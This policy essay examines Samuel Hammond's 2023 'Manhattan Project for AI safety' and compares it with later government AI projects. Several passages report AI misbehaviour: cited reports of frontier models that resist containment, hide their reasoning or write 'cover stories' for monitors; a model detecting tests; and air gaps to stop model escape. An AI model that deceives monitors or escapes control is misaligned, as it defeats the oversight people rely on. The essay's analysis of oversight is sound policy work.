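# Samuel Hammond's 2023 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

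## Hammond's case for a government project

In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond proposed in *Politico* that the US government run a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", a crash program to learn how to keep very capable artificial intelligence under control, modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. A week later he described the plan at greater length in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a post for his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI is a think tank that tries to bring Silicon Valley and Washington closer together. Hammond's plan was a safety project, meaning a government crash program whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Several later proposals under the same name were race projects, whose stated purpose is to reach advanced AI before a rival country.

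Hammond came to AI from social policy. His staff biography at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists earlier jobs at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and as an economist for the Canadian government. FAI launched its AI program in April 2023, the month before the essay. He still works there, and in November 2026 he signed *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* as director of the program, now called Super Intelligence Policy.

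### The spring of 2023

The essay appeared two months after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, and GPT-4 was then the leading one.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed, and the letter has since reached 31,810 signatures. Nine days after publishing it, the institute clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that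 it did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

Then on 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). They talked about transparency, testing AI systems and protecting those systems from attackers, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). Hammond dismissed such meetings as "tea and biscuits" and wanted the government to compel the companies to cooperate.

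### What the project would study, and its historical model

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because developers produce a model through a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, instead of writing its behavior line by line. A model that gives good outputs in a test may not do so elsewhere.

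Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. The field was young in the summer of 2023, when *Common Sense on AI*, an article Hammond co-wrote for American Affairs, compared it to neuroscience for artificial brains. Hammond cites an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons (the small computing units) in GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Only about 1,000 of those explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did. The more interesting neurons tended to serve several purposes at once, which makes them hard to describe. The method also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it helps little with the newest model, where the need is greatest.

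The original Manhattan Project was the US program that designed and built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, under the Army's direction. The physicist Leo Szilard warned early that a bomb might be possible, but many colleagues thought the prospect remote. The government committed itself only after experimental results changed their minds. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* retells this history and predicts a similar turn for AI. Private firms helped enrich the uranium, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* contrasts this arrangement with today's AI industry.

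Hammond conceded that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics, but he had institutional reasons for using it. In a late-2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, the host Gus Docker asked whether the Apollo program would be a better model, since the Manhattan Project had produced dangerous weapons. Hammond answered that both programs came from a time when the government gave the people in charge a goal and wide discretion over how to reach it. But some of the research he had in mind would be dangerous, which made it more like the Manhattan Project than Apollo.

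### The argument

Hammond's argument begins with forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. He distinguished "weak" AGI, a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, from "strong" AGI, which also has robotic abilities. The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. By May 2023, those users expected weak AGI in 2026, whereas two years earlier they had expected it around 2040. They expected strong AGI about five years after weak AGI. Hammond wrote that once AI could do AI research, superintelligence would be the next milestone.

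If the date was right, ordinary government would be too slow. A US agency normally publishes a draft rule, collects public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect, and agencies that share a subject also have to agree among themselves. Hammond (2023), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, later told a House subcommittee that the White House budget office was already two years late with AI guidance that a 2020 law required.

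But the testimony also contains evidence against this argument. In October 2023, five months after the essay, President Biden had used an executive order and an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to impose safety-testing requirements on developers of the largest models. Hammond approved of this. So the government had a quicker tool than notice and comment, and could use it without a crash program. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

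Hammond's economic argument is that companies underinvest in safety research. Serious interpretability research needs access to the largest models and millions of dollars to train and retrain variants of them. Academics lack both, while companies have the access and the money but little reason to spend it on a model that no customer will buy, such as one made deliberately less efficient so that researchers can understand it better. *Common Sense on AI* calls this a public goods problem. Everyone benefits from safety knowledge, so no single firm captures enough of the benefit to pay for it. Hammond and his co-authors credited OpenAI and Anthropic with intensive alignment work but worried that the results would become trade secrets.

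From there Hammond concluded that the government should both fund the research and direct it. Underinvestment justifies only the funding, since a government can correct it with grants and a shared supercomputer while leaving everyone free to decide what to study. The case for directing the research is that each lab feels pressure to move fast because the others do, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In the interview Hammond added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both built unusual governance structures in case they became the first to build AGI and gained runaway market power. He thought that if the companies themselves expected normal competition to break down, the government might as well step in and make the work a joint venture.

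Within two months, Hammond was less firm about this last step. In *Developing a National AI Strategy*, a July comment to the White House science office, Hammond (2023) wrote that a joint venture "may become prudent" as strong AGI came within reach, and that it could be modeled on either the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. His first requirement was now an agency to oversee the companies. He also wrote that the primary goal of US strategy should be to become the first nation to develop AGI and deploy it safely, so the safety project was already partly meant to win a race.

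### The forecast since 2023

Hammond's urgency depended on the Metaculus date. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted the underlying question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, and it is still open. The median forecast has changed as follows.

| Date of forecast | "Weak" AGI | "Strong" AGI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, as Hammond cited it | 2026 | about 2031 |
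| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In Metaculus's latest figures, the middle half of forecasts for weak AGI falls between September 2026 and November 2029. The forecast date for weak AGI is now about a year later than when Hammond wrote. The date for strong AGI moved away from the one he used for a long period, but is now slightly earlier than it.

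The slip reflects how the question is defined more than it reflects progress in AI. Hammond described weak AGI as competing with a college graduate on most tasks, but the question depends on four specific tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026 that models had already passed three of them: a weak form of the Turing test, in which a program must be mistaken for a person in conversation; a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns; and the SAT college entrance exam. Only a classic Atari video game remained. Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, whereas Hammond's definition requires one system that can do everything.

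Hammond was closer to right about the speed of AI progress than most people in 2023 would have guessed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. In his November 2026 announcement, Hammond wrote that frontier models make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon and that they are already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition", a standard by which 2026 was not too early a date.

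### Why neither a pause nor European rules

Hammond expected AGI to arrive whatever the United States did, because the cost of training large models kept falling. He thought only a worldwide crackdown could prevent it, and he considered that implausible. He also believed that people would learn how powerful systems fail mainly by testing larger ones, which a pause would forbid. He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project tried to master atomic weapons, not to slow their construction.

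*Common Sense on AI* makes a more political objection, that a country that stops alone risks falling behind, so a ban has to be global and backed by force. The article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, who had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. This objection is a serious problem for an indefinite worldwide ban, but it is much weaker against the six-month delay in training at a few companies that the letter's signers had requested.

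The two camps were closer than they sounded. The signers also wanted public money for technical safety research. Hammond accepted that his project might find solid grounds for "shutting it all down", and his risk tiers would have kept the largest training runs out of private facilities. But he objected to stopping before anyone had the evidence. A related position has since gained ground inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published a letter about being able to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signers he had talked to wanted the option to slow down, not a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports 1,224 signers and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

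Hammond objected that Europe's rules would fall on the wrong people. In May 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and he understood one draft to ban unlicensed language models even when their makers were outside Europe. He argued that this would stifle open-source research and delay useful products, while criminals could still use open-source models. He also argued that heavy regulation would give established industries a way to protect themselves, and that lawmakers would end up arguing about music royalties instead of superintelligence.

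Hammond supported some regulation. *Common Sense on AI* favors encouraging the spread of existing models through the economy, but requiring companies that build bigger ones to declare large training runs and get approval first. A segment of Hammond's conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright 2023), is titled "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom". In July Hammond proposed a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply, and in December he told Congress that the American threshold was in some ways the inverse of the EU's "blanket" approach. That description poorly fits the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, which grades its duties by risk and has its own compute threshold for the largest general-purpose models.

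### The five functions

Hammond gave the project five jobs.

1. **Coordinating the companies.** The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence, write common safety protocols and stop racing one another.
2. **Secure government data centers.** The government would build its own facilities, with the companies' help, behind an air gap, a deliberate disconnection from outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond suggested an office of the Department of Energy as overseer.
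3. **Compulsory safety collaboration.** Companies would have to work together on alignment, and would have to train and test any model that posed a safety risk inside the secure facilities.
4. **Testbeds for outside researchers.** Academics and other independent scientists would get to examine the insides of large models such as GPT-4, which few of them could otherwise do, and the field of interpretability would grow as a result.
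5. **A cloud platform for government.** Agencies would train their own models on public hardware, which would keep sensitive data private and leave the state less dependent on any one company.

The testbeds and the cloud platform need little more than an appropriation from Congress, and Hammond presented the testbeds as an extension of an existing federal initiative, the National AI Research Resource. Compulsory collaboration and coordination in the form Hammond wanted both need legal power over private companies, but he named no statute in his post that would grant it. He proposed embedding project officials in the Department of Energy or in a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and negotiating the details of the safety rules with the companies.

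## How the project would train and test dangerous models

In Hammond's plan, the project's officials and the companies would first agree on which research the project should leave alone. His post for the Foundation for American Innovation divides AI work into three risk tiers that resemble the safety levels of biology laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms.

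### The three tiers

| Tier | What falls in it | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose its plans to the government in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private |
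| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Work only inside secure government data centers, under official oversight |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. Hammond compared red research to "gain of function" experiments, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Companies in the project could do their own red research at the government sites, and would also work on a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models yet. Every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the project, would have to disclose orange and red research.

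Sam Altman had recently endorsed a version of these tiers, with an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce them. Hammond preferred to start in the United States. He pointed out that the atomic agency originated in a 1946 American report that had grown out of the Manhattan Project.

Hammond left the exact boundaries to negotiation. Frontier models soon far exceeded his one concrete marker, a small step up from GPT-4, so read literally, the proposal would now put most of the leading companies' new training in the red tier. The rule on weights also has a gap, since it binds only companies that American law can reach. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, are not far behind the leaders in quality, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Its example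 is DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

### Where the red line falls

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Hammond suggested using a compute threshold as a stand-in for danger. He added that the threshold might have to fall when someone found a more efficient way to train models.

He gave no number, so take an invented one. Suppose the red tier begins at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and researchers then find a method that produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation. The line must fall to a quarter of its old value:

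10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 operations

If the government left the threshold unchanged, a company could legally train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in its own data center. With the new method, that model would match one that previously required 3.6 × 10^26 operations, well inside the red tier.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The hypothetical threshold therefore starts at almost five times that amount and drops to just above it after the first improvement. A second improvement of the same size would push the threshold below GPT-4. The government would also have to learn of each improvement, and a lab has a motive to keep quiet about a method if disclosing it would move the lab's next training run into a government facility.

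The number of large runs is growing too. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold had been fixed at that level, the government would have had to make room for dozens of projects within two years.

The government might use the Defense Production Act to force companies into those facilities, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests. Under the act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of the materials and facilities those contracts need. Full use of these powers might amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

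The sites would also need protection from thieves. Hammond's air gap was meant to keep models from escaping, but a building that held the world's most powerful models would also attract major spy agencies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites Sella Nevo, lead author of a report on the subject by the research organization RAND, as saying that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest of RAND's security levels. That level is meant to stop state hacking groups with a thousand or more staff. The government has little of this security in place. Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's present capacity insufficient for extreme threats from frontier AI and proposes a larger testing center with its own high-security computers.

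### Building the dangerous model first

Hammond wanted the government to use its own data centers to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that researchers had reason to think dangerous. Companies train a model when they expect to earn the money back. A government could pay for a larger one years earlier and learn what such models can do before computing became cheap enough for companies to build them.

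Hammond saw value in OpenAI's policy of releasing models while they were still weak and learning from how people used them. But he thought the market would leave much unexplored. Researchers at the red sites would push models to their limits to see whether deception or power-seeking emerged. They would also deliberately train some models to be bad, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed, to see in advance how an AI might go wrong. Hammond considered this too risky for a private company.

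Hammond acknowledged that such a project could cause the disaster it was set up to study. He granted that a very large training run might lead directly to the kind of superintelligence Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, through a jump in ability too fast for people to respond to, known as a hard takeoff. He still preferred to test for a hard takeoff under controlled conditions, where the staff might "catch an unfriendly AI in the act". He argued that if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believed, either humanity was "dead anyway" or the project would supply real evidence for shutting AI development down.

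This is a good answer to someone who expects a company to build the same model a few years later with fewer precautions. It works less well for the training runs with "no obvious commercial value" that Hammond also wanted, because if no company would ever build a model, all of the risk from that model comes from the project.

The "dead anyway" argument also leaves out the possibility that alignment may be hard but solvable with enough time, in which case building the dangerous model early uses up some of that time. Hammond could answer that the time is of little use without such models, because nobody can study deception in a system too weak to deceive. Much then depends on how much larger each training run is than the last. A series of small increases would probably give some warning before the dangerous run, but Hammond wrote of pushing the scaling laws (the observed patterns by which models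 improve with more computation and data) "to their limit".

The companies have since carried out something close to this experiment. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report for Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the labs' internal debates. They said the strongest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Hammond hoped such evidence would settle whether to stop, but so far it has not. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Government scientists with no commercial stake might agree sooner, but they would face the same technical question, and the researchers closest to it disagree.

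Mills's sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An unfriendly AI is much harder to catch misbehaving if it can tell that it is being tested.

### Looking inside the models

Hammond's answer to this problem was interpretability. He wanted most government data centers not reserved for red projects to serve as a "jobs program" for the field, because examining a model by hand takes a lot of labor. Independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center would help choose the research, or even run the project.

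Hammond's evidence that the field needed help was the GPT-2 experiment, in which only about one neuron in 300 received a good explanation. Even that figure overstates the method's success, because OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* claims less for these explanations than Hammond did. GPT-4 both wrote and graded the explanations, and a score of 0.8 meant that, by its own grading, an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's behavior on the text that activated it most strongly. The researchers did not try to explain the mechanism behind that behavior, and the method worked less well on larger models.

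OpenAI has since built, on a small scale, some of the inefficient but more understandable models that Hammond thought companies would not pay for. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. On 20 simple tasks, the part of a sparse model that performed the task was about one-sixteenth the size of the corresponding part of an ordinary model of similar ability.

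The researchers could then trace some behavior completely. One model used 12 components and 9 connections to decide whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Another counted nested brackets by averaging over all the text it had read, and from this the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would confuse it. But each mechanism took about a day of a researcher's work to trace, and Gao and colleagues expect that models of this type will probably never match the most capable models.

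Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for frontier models that turns the numbers inside a working model into readable text. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, explains that the method trains two copies of the model together. One describes the internal numbers in words, and the other has to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Because the explainer is a copy of the model it explains, it is no stronger than that model, which removes the limitation that worried Hammond most about the GPT-2 work.

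The tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26 percent of transcripts from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Anthropic also tried it on a model it had deliberately misaligned, the kind of research Hammond thought private companies would avoid. AI agents investigating that model did better with the tool than without it, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Dubach puts the success rate with the tool at 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the alternatives.

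*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, concludes that current methods for looking inside models leave many behaviors unexplained and are hard to apply to frontier models. It adds that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Many methods examine a simpler stand-in, which can compute the same answers as the real model in a different way, so finding no sign of deception in the stand-in does not show that the original is honest. Staff at a red site today could sometimes discover a danger by looking inside a model, but they could not certify that it was safe.

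### What the money would buy

Hammond compared the cost of the original Manhattan Project, $24 billion in today's dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. That $24 billion would pay for 120 such training runs. The estimate was reasonable, since Altman put the cost at more than $100 million, according to Fortune.

But Hammond asked for only "several billion dollars". At, say, $5 billion, the project could have paid for 25 runs like GPT-4's or a single run 25 times as expensive. The final run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs of models it released. At that ratio, $24 billion would pay for the development of 12 models like GPT-4, not 120. The government could have saved some of this money by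 learning from the companies what already worked, though that would have helped more with matching their models than with surpassing them.

In 2023 the plan was still affordable. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year, so even $5 billion would have been more than eleven times as much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion every three months. At that rate it would spend the whole $24 billion in a little over seven months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

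The large technology companies spend far more than Hammond's $24 billion. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter, those four companies together spent $24 billion about every ten days.

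That comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of this money goes into data centers that will serve customers for years. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known training run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. On that measure, several billion dollars would still buy a larger run than any on public record. But Poleg's figures spread the cost of the hardware over its working life, whereas Hammond wanted the government to own its data centers, which would mean paying for them up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

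### Could the government still get ahead?

The project could get ahead of the trend in the size of training runs, but only if it were much larger than Hammond described. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 percent of the country's economic output, which today would be about $122 billion a year. The Apollo program reached twice that share. In July 2025, they estimated that a national project with Apollo-level funding could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

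Much of that lead would come from pooling computers that private companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho think that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would by itself speed up progress by about a year. Hammond wanted public money to complement private research, but a project that pooled computers this way would have to take over the companies' main resource. Even then, a much larger training run requires preliminary experiments that must be done in sequence, and money does little to shorten them.

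The government may have less need to get ahead now, because the companies already have the early knowledge that Hammond wanted it to gain. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The government could learn much from these models through the orange tier's disclosure and testing rules, at a small fraction of the cost of building its own.

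Access would not give it control over how the companies train and use the models. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Hammond's red tier would have required the companies to train such models in air-gapped government facilities. Instead, they train them mostly on computers rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

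## Later government AI projects compared with Hammond's

Later projects to beat China to advanced AI have much in common with Hammond's safety project. Both build very powerful models and need secure computers and AI companies' best researchers. They differ in purpose, in who may study the models, and in what would halt the work.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this a forecast rather than a recommendation, but also argued that a government project was the only sane option.

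In his account, the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

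Much of this resembles Hammond's red tier, and safety was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons too. He expected competing startups to rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because their alignment measurements look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should choose, but he wants a chain of command serious enough to make the choice. This would only weakly restrain the project, because the same officials would be responsible for winning the race.

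Outside scientists have no role in Aschenbrenner's Project. He thought that public computing for academics, which is close to Hammond's fourth function, missed the scale of the problem. The checks he proposed are political. He suggested that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials, since the original Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He also wanted to include close allies in the Project and to offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries that gave up their own superintelligence programs.

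Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year or two left, and the labs have not merged. But he guessed that one of the first frightening demonstrations might be an AI that could hack critical systems on its own, and hacking is the danger the government's 2026 testing program addresses.

### The Commission's race to AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations between the two countries. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher standard than Hammond's, which was the ability of a typical college graduate.

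They asked Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked it to have the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The plan would therefore mainly compel suppliers, while the leading labs would receive contracts.

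The recommendation contains nothing about safety research, outside access or stopping. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. That is a reason to care who builds AGI first, but it does not address loss of control, because it matters much less which government owns a system if nobody can control it.

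Kuiken also described the original Manhattan Project as a set of contracts with industry, which leaves out the Army's control of the work. A program made up only of contracts, which Congress has not created, would leave today's labs in charge of their models and give them more money and a government customer that wants results quickly.

### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," Wright said, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN. He added that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first.

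The day's event was more modest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes scientists from nine national laboratories spending the day trying out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems and judging the answers. The government's scientists were testing the companies' models as customers.

President Trump created the larger program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and places it within a race for technological dominance. But the Mission is meant to apply AI to science, and the U.S. Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

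The department is to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents would propose hypotheses and help run experiments in robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 suitable problems, in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

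Companies and universities join by agreement, and the department vets everyone who uses the platform. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* lists the company among the partners. Outside scientists get access to powerful government computers, as Hammond wanted, but they use them to study fusion or new materials, whereas he wanted them to study the AI itself. The order has no stopping rule, which matters less for a model that predicts an alloy's properties than for the general systems the Commission wanted.

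### Attempts to combine speed and safety

Around the time Trump returned to office, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, wrote a commentary for the Las Vegas Review-Journal titled *How Trump can make AI safe*. He agreed with the Commission that the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI, but wanted it to cover alignment as well as capabilities. Under his proposal, the government would greatly increase funding for unusual approaches to alignment that other funders neglect, and would pursue many of them at once. He argued that an AI nobody could control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would.

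Rosenblatt's plan depends on the claim that the best alignment research also makes models more capable. If so, a country gives up little by working on safety, but the case for public money is weaker, because companies already have a reason to pay for research that improves their products. Public money would be needed mainly for ideas too uncertain for any company to fund, which may be why Rosenblatt stressed long shots.

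He also left the order of work unclear. At one point he wanted America to solve alignment first, which implies that capabilities must sometimes wait, but in his conclusion the project pursues both. He proposed no rule for what to do when a new model is more capable than the last and harder to control.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse worked on that case in detail. Her *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* assumes that the government has already taken over AGI development, probably to beat its rivals, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should do it. She proposes seven features:

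1. **Reporting.** Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly to the project's leaders and have a protected way to dissent.
2. **Pauses.** Both staff and leaders can halt work in an emergency, and each new stage needs a positive argument that it is safe.
3. **A board.** Technical experts have legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse the training of new models.
4. **Audits.** Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
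5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries and plans for crises such as the theft of a model.
6. **Verification research.** Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to any agreement to limit AI.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems get when they do AI research themselves.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a set list, and each time "effective compute" grows by a certain factor. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so it avoids some of the problems with a fixed threshold. The number of reports would still depend on the factor chosen. At the time she wrote, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project's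 effective compute grew a hundredfold, it would produce six reports at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's.

She gives no figure for how much danger should trigger a pause. The companies' safety policies did not define their own thresholds well enough to copy, and she expects that developing better ones will take significant research. Until then the board would have to rely on judgment, but its members would at least have the power to refuse. She also wants the project's leaders to be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence suggests they should.

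The table sets these plans beside Hammond's.

| Project | Purpose | Who builds the models | Are companies compelled? | Who may study the models | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Learn to control advanced AI | Companies and the government, in government data centers | Yes, for risky work | Project staff, plus outside scientists for models like GPT-4 | Proof that alignment is too hard, but no set rule |
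| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Stay ahead of authoritarian rivals and manage superintelligence | Merged labs at a secure site | In effect | A vetted core team | A decision by its leaders to delay |
| The Commission, 2024 | Reach AGI first | Companies under contract | Suppliers must put its orders first | Not specified | Not specified |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Speed up science | National laboratories with partners | No | Vetted researchers, mainly as users | Not specified |
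| Rosenblatt | Lead in both capabilities and alignment | Public and private researchers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Make a central AGI project less risky | The government project | Possibly | Internal auditors and an expert board | A risk threshold, an emergency halt or the board's refusal |

Hammond's plan has the clearest safety purpose and the widest access, but its stopping rule is hardly firmer than Aschenbrenner's. Hammond did not say how strong the evidence for a shutdown had to be or who would act on it. Without a firm stopping rule, a safety project could turn into a race project if its leaders changed its purpose, because the data centers and staff would already be in place.

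### What the government does in late 2026

The government now carries out parts of Hammond's plan, mostly by agreement with AI companies. The government came closest to his orange tier in October 2023, with President Biden's executive order. Developers who planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their plans, precautions and safety test results to the government. The order did not specify which tests they had to run, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Trump revoked it a month before the first known model of that size came out, so the rule had little time to work.

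The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements left out other leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

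A new testing program followed in June 2026 under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A company may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

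The 2026 order differs from Hammond's plan most in its timing. His rules would have applied before a dangerous training run began, whereas the order's review comes shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for some time. Anthropic released its Mythos model to its own staff about a month before the government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Kasten thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but considered internal use the bigger question.

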